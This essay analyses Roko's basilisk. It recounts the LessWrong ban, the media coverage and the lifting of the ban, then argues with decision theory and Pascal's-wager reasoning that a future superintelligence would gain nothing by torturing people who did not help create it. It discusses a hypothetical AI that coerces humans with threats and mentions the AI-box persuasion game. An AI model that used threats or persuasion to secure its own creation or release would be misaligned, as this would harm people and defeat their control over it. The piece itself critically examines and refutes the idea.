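RationalWiki's editors were less reliable about Roko's intent. They took his argument as an advertisement for Yudkowsky's AI project, when he had meant it as an objection to the design. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who tried to correct the record in 2015, complained that the wiki's editors claimed people used the basilisk to attract believers and donations, but gave no example of anyone doing so. Other publications then repeated the claim. Business Insider, for instance, wrote that the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them.

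In June 2014, the MetaFilter post *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* copied word for word RationalWiki's sentence about people who had "suffered serious psychological distress". Academics relied on the wiki too. The anthropologist Beth Singler cited its copy of the deleted post in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), which discusses the basilisk as a form of religion.

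Yudkowsky joined the argument two and a half years after the deletion, when he started an uncensored thread on Reddit. There he tried to replace the name "Roko's basilisk" with an obscene one. According to RationalWiki's unfriendly account, he repeatedly told his critics that they were wrong but refused to explain why, because he considered the explanation risky. This did little to persuade outsiders that he had a good answer.

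### Slate, xkcd and the end of the ban

The idea reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach argued that people committed to timeless decision theory (TDT) make this kind of blackmail more likely by thinking about it, because an AI that saw it would work on them would have reason to try it. He did not claim that the basilisk was likely to exist, but he wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the argument's premises. He also quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objected that Auerbach had never established how many members believed in the basilisk, if any did.

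In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd ran a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player plays an AI and tries to persuade the other to release it. The strip's hover text mentions Roko's basilisk. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), members expected a wave of curious visitors and noticed that RationalWiki was the top search result. One said Yudkowsky could hardly complain about where people learned of the basilisk after censoring discussion of it on his own site for years.

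Yudkowsky posted a long comment on Reddit's xkcd forum anyway, attacking RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. Moderators removed it under their rule about being nice and later restored an edited version. Members of the LessWrong thread were fairly blunt about his handling of the affair. One drafted a light-hearted apology for him to use, and another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, arguing that nobody can mock people for being terrified of something they sell as a toy. Members also complained that Yudkowsky had expelled a number of people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning some months earlier. One of those expelled had noticed that several of them had taken part in discussions of the Slate article. Yudkowsky answered that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only those who mocked the basilisk.

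LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, after more than five years, and published a wiki page explaining the argument and the controversy.

The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in her video for "Flesh Without Blood" that same year, and in 2018 Elon Musk discovered that she had made the same pun before him. He contacted her about it, and The Conversation reported that they appeared as a couple at the Met Gala that May.

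### What the ban showed about belief in the argument

Yudkowsky's five-year ban on discussing the basilisk shows, at most, what one moderator thought, and he gave a reason for it other than believing the argument. Many critics, however, reasoned that nobody would ban an argument for that long unless they believed it. As recently as 2026, West Coast Stat Views introduced the basilisk as a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website and cited the ban.

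In his 2014 account, which the Alignment Forum article quotes, Yudkowsky said he had been shocked that someone could think he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people, and then promptly publish it. He worried about the whole family of similar ideas, since somebody might find a version that avoided the obvious objections, though it had never occurred to him that Roko was right about an AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He saw no reason to leave the post up, because he thought none of these ideas could benefit anyone who read them. He compared publishing it to painting Langford's deadly image on a wall.

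Yudkowsky's 2010 comment fits this account fairly well. He wrote about "distant superintelligences" in general, and he expected a Friendly AI to protect people from blackmailers. He also doubted that anyone knew enough to put themselves in danger. But the critics were right that he treated thinking about such threats as possibly dangerous in itself, and he said so in capital letters. Auerbach had come close to this explanation when he wrote that Yudkowsky censored the topic because he believed the idea was dangerous, not because he believed the AI would exist. Yudkowsky himself said only that some variant of the idea might be dangerous.

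Bensinger wrote that commenters on the forum had promptly rejected Roko's argument, and the Alignment Forum article gives the same account. RationalWiki's editors, who had no wish to flatter LessWrong, also say that the original comments contained extensive refutations. Gwern, a longtime member, thought that only a few people took the basilisk very seriously, and in a 2016 reader survey most respondents reported no anxiety about it.

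A few people clearly did take the idea seriously. RationalWiki describes commenters on the original post who complained that reading it had made their own punishment more likely, and forum members who tried to work out how to erase the traces from which an AI could reconstruct them. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, MIRI's former advocacy director, said that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. The Alignment Forum article therefore goes slightly too far in suggesting that the moderation was critics' only evidence of serious concern. Critics also had evidence that a minority was worried, but they wrote as if the whole forum was.

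Nobody can now say how large that minority was in 2010. Copies of the deleted discussion survive, but they include only people who commented before Yudkowsky removed it, not readers who were too frightened to write anything. The person at the institute who had nightmares chose to remain anonymous, and Yudkowsky did not identify the readers he said the post had damaged. Once the ban was in force, members who thought the argument was nonsense could not say so at any length on the forum, so their silence looked the same as that of people who believed it. Outsiders had little evidence except the ban, which is partly why so many of them inferred so much from it.

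### Whether the ban was a sensible way to handle a hazard

Yudkowsky had to act before anyone had examined the argument carefully. He reasoned that one should remove a post that has no possible benefit and some chance of doing harm, however small. Applying this to Roko's post requires two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the post had no possible benefit. Roko was pointing out what he took to be a flaw in the design of a superintelligence, and if he had been right, the institute would have wanted to know. The second is that deleting the post would reduce the number of people who read it.

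Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post drew attention to the basilisk for years. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide information often draws attention to it. One commenter had worked on related questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Roko had partly used his ideas. He defended Yudkowsky's intentions and thought that most people were better off not knowing the argument, but he concluded that the deletion was clearly a mistake because it had led more people to read about the basilisk.

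Bostrom had anticipated something like this in his paper on information hazards, where he wrote that "in many cases, the best response is no response", meaning that one should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Ignoring Roko's post would probably have worked, as LessWrong's usual treatment of strange posts suggests. According to RationalWiki, members regularly posted silly extrapolations of the forum's ideas, and other members voted them down and forgot them. Roko was better known than most people who posted such things, and his argument had already given someone nightmares, so it might have lasted a little longer, but it is very unlikely that it would have reached Slate.

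After the ban ended, one LessWrong member made a good reply to all this, which was that people hear about censorship only when it fails. If moderators across the internet try to suppress 100 dangerous posts and succeed with 99, the public will know only about the one spectacular failure. The member pointed to Reddit, where moderators can remove comments without telling their authors, and where one large technology forum had automatically removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. The Alignment Forum article calls the basilisk an unusual, isolated incident from which it may be impossible to draw strong conclusions.

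The affair shows what was wrong with this attempt at suppression, but not that suppressing dangerous information usually backfires. The quiet removals on Reddit worked because nobody knew there was anything to look for. Yudkowsky instead publicly shouted at a well-known member, suggested that the idea might be dangerous, and then forbade everyone to mention it. Bensinger argued that if Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it with a public scolding. If he thought nobody could, or later came to think so, Bensinger considered continuing the ban a poor way to teach people how to treat real hazards.

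The private message that Yudkowsky later wished he had sent would have avoided the first mistake, but it would not have helped people who had already read the post. The ban would have harmed them even if no outsider had ever heard of it, because they needed to know why the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky believed that experts should not discuss a potential hazard at all, even to explain why it fails, in case someone cleverer used the explanation to make it work. When he set out some of his objections in 2014, he wrote that he was doing so reluctantly and holding others back. A frightened reader in 2010 could therefore find out that Yudkowsky considered the subject too dangerous to discuss, but had much more trouble finding out why he thought the threat would not work.

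## Why a future AI would have no reason to carry out the threat

Commenters who rejected Roko's argument in July 2010 mostly said that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people, because by the time it exists, those it might have frightened into helping have already helped or not. In 2014 Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but he admitted that timeless decision theory (TDT), which he invented, gave people a reason to question this objection. He added that nobody knows enough about such an AI for its threat to work. Philosophers have written far more about blackmail in general than about the basilisk, and some of their work helps to show how strong these objections are.

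### Punishing people after the fact

If the AI arrives in 2060 and learns that a woman who read Roko's post in 2010 gave nothing toward creating it, punishing her would use computing power and change nothing in 2010. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would therefore leave her alone, just as Bob would leave Alice alone if he followed CDT.

Threats between people have a similar weakness, which the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg described in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, later reprinted by RAND (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, a victim resists or complies, and a threatener accepts that choice or punishes the victim. He listed four ways to make a costly threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

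An AI that does not exist yet cannot make its threat credible in the usual ways. It cannot leave a deposit in 2010 that it will lose if it backs down, and it has no reputation for madness. Readers may well be unsure what would be rational for a superintelligence, but the AI did not cause that uncertainty.

This argument assumes CDT, and philosophers still disagree about whether CDT is right. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT voluntarily loses money on average. A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), is closer to the basilisk. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach the city. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect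 lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is safe in the city, paying gains her nothing, so a CDT agent would keep the money. She knows this while still in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves her there. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest travellers equally often, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would not loses $990,000. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which develops the ideas behind TDT and updateless decision theory (UDT), she should pay even though she has already received the benefit.

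Roko's AI would be in a similar position, with its existence corresponding to the lift and the punishment to the payment owed afterwards. If an agent keeps promises even when doing so leaves it worse off, because it benefits from being the sort of agent that does, it might carry out threats for the same reason.

But an AI would have to reason this way about the past from the beginning, and there is no reason to expect every intelligent machine to end up doing so. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), can rewrite its own code, and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Before the copy is made, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. Once the copy exists, the agent no longer has that reason, because rewriting itself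 would not change the copy. In general, a CDT agent rewrites itself to do well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but still does badly in problems that began before it.

Roko's readers all decide whether to help create the AI before it exists. An AI that started out with causal decision theory (CDT) could have good reason to become an agent that reliably carries out threats against people who have yet to decide, but it would have no reason to start punishing people for decisions they made before it existed. Its builders would have to make it care about those earlier decisions, deliberately or by accident.

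An AI might also punish people because it wanted to. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, observes that a vengeful agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) will accept a loss to hurt a blackmailer. Likewise, an AI with a grudge against people who gave too little would not need an unusual decision theory to punish them. But Roko tried to derive the punishment from good aims and clever reasoning, and his argument does not explain where such a grudge would come from.

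Schwarz had refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and one of his counterexamples to FDT resembles the basilisk. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and nothing he does now can change that. Schwarz finds this result strange.

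An AI that punished people in order to have been created would be reasoning much as the son does. Its case would be weaker, because a donor in 2010 is not running the AI's program, while the son and his father at least follow the same theory.

### What people would have to know about the AI

In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, each player can rely on the other to cooperate because both run the same program. In 2014, Yudkowsky described what happens without that guarantee. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment and help, and then to avoid using resources to punish anyone. This is like defecting against a partner who expected cooperation. To rule it out, people would need to know very well how the AI reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge needed to become a target, even on purpose.

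To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one person's help is worth *b* = 100 to the AI, and the AI loses *c* = 1 by punishing one person. If the AI really has a policy of punishing people who do not help, the person helps with probability *q* = 0.10. Without such a policy, the person would help with probability *q* − *d*, so *d* is the part of the probability that depends on the AI's real policy. For someone who is equally frightened whatever the AI will really do, *d* is zero.

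With the punishing policy, the AI gets *q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *c* on average, which is 10 − 0.9 = 9.1. Without the policy, it gets (*q* − *d*) × *b*. The AI's gain from the policy is the difference, *d* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *c*.

| *d* | AI's average with the policy | AI's average without it | Gain from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 10 | −0.9 |
| 0.009 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 5 | 4.1 |

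An effect of less than one percentage point is therefore enough to make the policy worthwhile. If punishment used fewer resources, say 0.001 per person, the break-even value of *d* would fall to 0.000009. A superintelligence with enormous computing power might well be able to punish people with that little, so showing that the policy isn't worthwhile requires showing that *d* is very close to zero.

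The AI's decision to punish probably has no influence on people who imagined it before anyone had built it. Two futures could be identical until the AI arrives and then differ only in whether it punishes people. In both, a reader in 2010 would see the same post and the same reply in capital letters, have the same nightmares and make the same donation. Her picture of the AI comes from Roko, other people on the forum and perhaps science fiction, and the real AI had no influence on any of them. By contrast, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the player, and the driver in the desert can question the traveller.

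Fear can bring in a lot of help without giving the AI a reason to punish anyone. Suppose frightened readers help half the time and other readers never do. Suppose 20% of readers would be frightened if the AI were going to punish those who didn't help, and 19% if it were not. The AI would then get 95% of the help without punishing anybody. *q* is 0.10, as before, but *d* is only 0.005, so at the original cost of 1 the policy loses 0.4 per person.

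*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a stronger connection between the human and the AI. In this proposal, the human doesn't have to simulate a superintelligence in detail, because both can consider the same simple question: would it benefit a superintelligence to torture people in proportion to how far they had decided not to help create it? Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on different sides of the universe performing the same calculation. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one result can infer the other. If the human and the AI were answering the question in the same way, the human's answer would be evidence of what the AI will do.

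This is a serious reply, since people often predict strangers quite well by working out what would benefit them. But the post allows that this question, unlike a sum, may have two answers, each of which would confirm itself. Punishing benefits the AI if people expect punishment and give in, but not if they expect none or refuse to give in. The post favours the first answer because large numbers of people are deeply disturbed by the basilisk. Their distress shows that the idea frightens people, but not that their fear depends on what the AI will actually do. It could raise *q* a great deal and leave *d* at zero.

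In a reply to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a commenter suggested trying to write, or at least outline, a program for an agent that would reason itself into such a belief. This could reveal something about two programs that can inspect each other, but a human in 2010 had no access to the AI's code.

The people who build the AI will know much more about it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them, which could make *d* quite large. But these programmers are already helping to create the AI, and if they saw that it was going to torture their neighbours, they could change the design. A policy that people can foresee may even have a negative *d*, because it gives them a reason to delay the AI or build a different one. The threat would work best on someone who could read the finished code but couldn't change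 it. Alice is in roughly that position in the simplified version of Roko's argument, but none of Roko's readers was.

### Refusing to give in

Yudkowsky thought it was obviously right to accept fair trades and ignore all blackmail. This policy is meant to remove the motive for threats, because an AI gains nothing by threatening someone it knows will never give in, however well that person understands the AI.

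*Functional Decision Theory* tests the policy on a case of "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) who finds the program running pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer, who predicted this, profits. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) would refuse even after receiving the demand, so a blackmailer who predicts her perfectly never makes it.

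Refusing protects her only if the blackmailer predicts it. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A refuser then loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, and a payer always loses $1,000, so refusing is better only when *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, so under FDT she should refuse. At 0.11%, she would lose $1,100, so she should pay. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake, since the average loss would then be only $110.) Even FDT, whose creators advertise its resistance to blackmail, therefore recommends paying when the blackmailer's error rate is above 0.1%.

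The basilisk's AI could be worse than this blackmailer in one respect. It arrives after people have made their choices, so it can look up who helped, and it could adopt one rule for everybody. Using the same figures as before, suppose that 20 readers out of 1,000 would help only because they knew the AI's real rule, while the other 980 would never help. Punishing all the refusers gains the AI 2,000 and loses it 980. Refusing firmly would not protect the 980, because the AI would be punishing them to influence the other 20. The AI would do better to spare anyone it knew no threat could have moved, but it might not be able to identify them. This is a gap in the policy of refusal, so the case against the basilisk has to rely here on the knowledge objection. In 2010 nobody could know the AI's real rule, so no readers would have helped because they knew it.

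Schwarz rejects the policy of refusing blackmail, even where prediction is very good. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Their disagreement matters less for the basilisk, because Roko's readers had received no threat, only another forum member's guess that a future AI might want to have made one.

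Schwarz also shows that people can resist blackmail without FDT. If a victim is so proud that he would rather ruin both sides than give in, refusing is rational for him even under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will probably leave him alone. Many people feel that way about threats of torture, and an AI that wanted their help would have to take that into account.

Not every theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem also recommends refusing blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades shares and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He demands $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An AI that follows evidential decision theory pays because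 paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though it has no effect on whether the scandal is real. This AI loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million. Someone who helps the basilisk to reassure herself that it will spare her may be making a similar mistake.

### Why nobody has proved that refusal works

No theorem shows whether TDT and UDT agents are immune or vulnerable to threats. This is difficult to settle because these agents consider what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different answer. A fixed procedure gives only one answer to a given problem, so this is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, the statement "if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box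 would contain a round square" would be true.

Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of supposing something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of functional decision theory relative to causal decision theory, though they consider it a technical problem, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. But Schwarz doubts that an agent's probabilities would even remain consistent after such a supposition.

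The missing account matters because it would have to settle which side adapts to the other. Threatening a victim who always refuses is pointless if the threatener adapts to her. But if she adapts to a threatener who always punishes refusal, she pays, as the countess paid the baron in Armstrong's example. Both descriptions are coherent, and the same problem arises when two AIs race to commit first. Refusing threats is therefore a sensible rule with good examples behind it, and Yudkowsky was probably right to recommend it, but he claimed more than anyone could prove when he called it obvious.

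### Telling threats from offers

Someone who wants to refuse all threats and accept all fair trades must also be able to tell them apart. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (Nesov, 2010), a LessWrong post from December 2010, begins with the usual test, which is that blackmail leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than if the other side had done nothing, while a trade includes at least one that is better. Nesov asked why that comparison should matter, since the other side has already acted by the time you have to decide and doing nothing is no longer possible. Yet without some such baseline, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and a stranger who does not blow up your car would count as giving you charity.

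The commenters offered several other tests for telling blackmail from trade. One was to ask what the other side would do if it thought you could not respond to incentives. Suppose a passer-by asks for $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. He is blackmailing you if he would have rescued the child anyway, but selling you a service if he cares nothing about children. A blackmailer could pass this test by changing its own preferences, as a commenter on Armstrong's boxed AI had already pointed out. Another commenter suggested asking whether you would want the other side to choose you. People are generally glad when a trader chooses them but would much rather a blackmailer chose somebody else.

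Both tests clearly classify the basilisk as a threat. An AI that thought people could not respond to incentives would have no reason to punish them, and nobody wants to be on its list. Difficult cases, such as firefighters' strikes in which each side accuses the other of endangering the public, are an obstacle to a general theorem, but they do not make it hard to recognise a threat of torture.

The comparison with trade also raises the question of why the AI would not offer a reward instead, which Roko's argument does not explain. In the illustration above, only one person in ten helps. If rewarding someone takes as many resources as punishing someone, rewarding the helpers would take 0.1 units per person, and punishing everyone else would take 0.9. People would also have less reason to oppose an AI they expected to be generous. This does not prove that an AI would choose rewards, because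 fear may motivate some people more than hope does. An AI that offered rewards would also still need people to know its real policy, since it could save even more resources by promising rewards and never giving them.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong post, avoids the issue of blackmail by presenting a version of the argument with no blackmailer. It asks readers to suppose that they may already be in a simulation, and to consider whether they should do everything they can to create an observer who is asking the same question and will suffer horribly for answering no. If a reader might be that observer, yes seems the safer answer.

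Refusing to give in to blackmail doesn't answer this argument, because nobody is making a threat. But if only people who answer yes create simulated observers, and everyone who considers the question reasons as the reader does, then nobody creates any if the reader answers no. Someone might still build these simulations for other reasons, but the reader has no evidence that anyone has, or that their creator would punish people for answering no rather than yes.

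### Whether a benevolent AI would torture anyone

Roko's AI is supposed to want to be created sooner because it cares about people. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who did not help it exist was "~0". He added that if he had ever expected this of a particular design, he "would just build a different AI instead". On this view, the premise that the AI is benevolent undermines the conclusion that it will torture people.

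He can seem to have won the argument by definition. Many people with decent values accept prison as a deterrent, and a programmer who sincerely wanted a benevolent AI might build one that simply added up benefits and harms. Roko called the punishment utilitarian, which raises the question of whether a utilitarian AI would choose it.

Such an AI would count the victim's suffering against punishing, as well as the computing power used. In the earlier illustration, *d* cannot be larger than *q*, because nobody can help with a probability below zero. With *q* at 0.10 and *b* at 100, the punishing policy can gain at most 10 − 0.9*c*, which is negative once *c* is more than about 11. If the AI considered torturing one person at least an eighth as bad as one person's help was good, it would never adopt the policy, even if everyone knew exactly what it would do.

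The help might be worth much more than that. Suppose one donor brings the AI's arrival forward by a minute, saving about 104 lives at 150,000 deaths a day. If *d* were at its maximum of 0.10, threatening 100 people would save about 1,040 lives and require the AI to punish 90 of them. A strict utilitarian might accept that if the punishment were fairly mild. If *d* were 0.0001, the same threat would save about one life, and the AI would still have to punish 90 people. So even an AI with no objection in principle to punishing innocent people would need a reason to think that its real policy had influenced them.

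A benevolent AI could more easily justify a mild penalty, such as making people who had not helped wait longer for some of its benefits, but few people would have been very frightened by that.

An AI with selfish or alien aims might have no objection to torture and could also prefer to exist sooner. Yudkowsky's point about humane values does not apply to such an AI, but the arguments about wasted effort and missing knowledge do. It would also lose the support of people whose reason for helping was that a good AI would save lives.

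## Why a tiny probability of terrible punishment does not settle the matter

The objections from decision theory don't prove that a future AI will never punish anyone. A worried reader can accept all of them, conclude that the threat is very unlikely, and still wonder whether to give in, since helping requires a limited sacrifice and the punishment might last for millions of years. Pascal reasoned this way about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* cites Ian Hacking's description of Pascal's argument as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

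Roko used similar reasoning in July 2010. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, someone in the original thread thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko asked why it should be so small, and added that the 10⁵⁰ lives he estimated were at stake could outweigh such odds anyway. On his figures, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10⁴⁸ lives on average, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing that would still be worth 10³⁹ lives.

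### Szabo's warning

In July 2012 the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo coined the term "Pascal's scams" for movements that ask people to hope for, or worry about, very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. His post did not mention the basilisk. According to *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, he confirmed in his comments that he was thinking of singularitarians, who expect a superintelligence to transform the world.

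Szabo's example was a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which seems to justify almost $1 million worth of effort. But when the evidence is poor, nobody can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, which would justify only $1 of effort. He added that people easily overlook some possible consequences, so their efforts to avoid a disaster may make it worse, and that believers can rarely suggest an affordable test of their belief. The basilisk has all of these problems. No experiment today could show how an unbuilt superintelligence will treat people who ignored it, and helping to build one might produce something worse.

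But not knowing a probability doesn't make it small. If someone thinks Szabo's two figures are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the gamble is worth about $500,000. Szabo's argument therefore also depends on his claim that people usually overestimate the chances of vivid imagined futures. That is plausible for a story as elaborate as Roko's, but less plausible for everything he called a scam. In a second post he listed suitcase nuclear bombs, solar power satellites and disasters caused by global warming, and there was much better evidence for the last of these than for the other two.

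LessWrong members objected that the Singularity Institute did not argue this way, because its staff considered the risks from AI quite probable. One critic replied that a donor also needs to know how much a donation to the institute would reduce the danger, and that the reduction could be tiny even if the danger was large. The same applies to the basilisk, because even if a superintelligence is very likely, someone deciding whether to help create it needs to know how much helping would change their own chance of punishment.

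### Multiplying the conditions

RationalWiki's editors list about a dozen assumptions that the basilisk requires, and argue that so long a chain is very unlikely to hold. The threat can do without some of them. The AI would not have to simulate anyone who was still alive when it arrived, and only this one AI would have to follow an unusual decision theory, whatever other superintelligences did. At least five conditions are harder to avoid:

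1. Somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can stop.
2. It is willing to torture people for what they did before it existed.
3. It has a reason to carry out the punishment when their choices can no longer change.
4. It can find the person, or make a copy that really is the same person.
5. The help it wanted is the help that this person could have given.

If each condition has a probability of 10% and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each has a probability of 50%, it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The second result is more than 3,000 times the first, yet most people would struggle to say whether 10% or 50% is the better guess for any of the five conditions.

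Some evidence suggests that the third condition deserves a low probability. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI would normally change its own goals so that it wanted to carry out its threats only if it cared how other agents would treat it and they could at least partly see its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably leave its goals alone. Roko's singleton has no rivals whose behavior it needs to influence, and his readers in 2010 could not see its goals.

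People who have thought about the subject give very different estimates. Roko's was 1 in 500. In a recent LessWrong discussion, a commenter recalled that when somebody asked whether the relevant probability could really be lower than 1 in 10²⁴, the decision theorist Nate Soares replied, "Flatly: yes." His reason was that a superintelligence would know that people could not tell whether it would follow through. That is a good reason to think the probability is low, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument must be far greater than 1 in 10²⁴.

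Multiplying probabilities can also produce an absurd forecast for an ordinary event. Suppose someone divides the delivery of a letter into ten steps and cautiously gives each a 90% chance of success. The forecast is then only a 35% chance that the letter arrives. If 99% of letters actually arrive, the average chance of success at each step must be about 99.9%. The small underestimates at each step compound, and dividing the delivery into 50 steps at 90% each would make the forecast even lower.

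The five conditions are not independent either. An AI willing to torture people for their past choices might well have made an effort to find them, so the fourth condition is more likely if the second is true. If each condition has a 10% probability on its own, the probability of all five could be anything from zero to 10%, depending on how they are connected. The correct method is to estimate each one assuming the earlier ones hold. There may also be several routes to the same punishment, such as an AI torturing people out of spite, and the probabilities of separate routes add up.

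Extra details make a story more gripping but less probable, as RationalWiki says. But RationalWiki goes too far in concluding that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is to be true, since good evidence also makes stories convincing.

Even if 1 in 100,000 is about right, that does not defeat the wager. Suppose that helping the AI means giving up the equivalent of one year of life, and that the punishment is a million years of torture, with each year counted as one year lost. Refusing then loses ten years on average, so helping looks like the better choice. If someone shows that the chance is only one in a billion, increasing the threatened punishment to 100 billion years raises the average loss to 100 years.

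### The AI that punishes helpers

The usual answer to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Pascal considered a God who rewards belief, but there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In the original thread, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to Roko's. RationalWiki reports that in 2020 Roko himself compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said the same objection refuted it.

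RationalWiki's example of such an AI is AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". AM blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills everyone except five people, and torments the survivors endlessly. Someone who had worked to create AM would have done better to work against it.

Other rivals are easy to invent. One AI might punish people who gave in to threats, to discourage other AIs from making such threats. Another might test the basilisk in a simulation, much as Nelson proposed to test a rogue AI, and punish it if it tortured people. If such wagers were sound, the basilisk would have to consider the risk of this punishment before hurting anybody.

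Suppose the chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of one that punishes people for helping is 0.9 in 100,000. The two risks mostly cancel, leaving a net chance of 1 in 1,000,000 of being punished for not helping. If the punishment lasts a million years, helping saves one year of punishment on average, which only equals the year given up to help. If it lasts ten million years, helping saves ten years and is worthwhile again, so making the threat ten times as long offsets the effect of the rival AI.

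Cancellation therefore defeats the wager only if it is exact. RationalWiki's editors say that nobody has reason to think one of these AIs much likelier than another. But if the possible loss has no limit, a difference of one part in a trillion is enough. (If the punishment is literally infinite, both choices have an infinite average loss, and comparing the averages no longer gives an answer.)

In real decisions, opposing possibilities rarely cancel out exactly. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, complains that philosophers invent gods with strange motives to escape the wager, while people who analyse real risks, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants, cannot reason that way. An engineer who finds a coolant leak does not ignore it just because some unknown fault might make the leak helpful. The many-gods objection is weak whenever there is real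 evidence for one possibility over its opposite, so its strength here depends largely on whether there is any such evidence for Roko's AI.

### Whether the famous version is likelier

Some worried readers on LessWrong see a reason to expect an AI that punishes those who did not help rather than one that punishes those who did. In the discussion where Soares's answer came up, one of them argued that the familiar basilisk is a focal point, an option people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For instance, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main railway station. Far more people have heard of the familiar basilisk than of its opposite, so an AI that wanted to influence people in the past might choose the threat they already knew. The reader also pointed out that someone who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still be confident that it will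 give up a pawn rather than a queen. In the same way, people might know that a future AI would want to exist without knowing anything else about it.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess has simple, complete rules and people have watched millions of games, while nobody has watched a superintelligence decide whether to punish people for what they did before it existed. Other commenters replied that how famous an idea is today has very little to do with which AI somebody eventually builds. If several AIs are possible, making one more likely makes others less likely, and some of those might punish the person who helped.

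The threat's fame also draws attention to how people respond to it. An AI that looked back for the best-known threat would find that most people who had heard of it laughed, argued or did nothing, so the obvious lesson would be that the threat does not work. It would also find some frightened people, but forum posts, not the AI, had frightened them. One commenter added that giving in to the most aggressive extortionist encourages others to make demands, just as more Vikings came after English kings paid earlier ones to leave.

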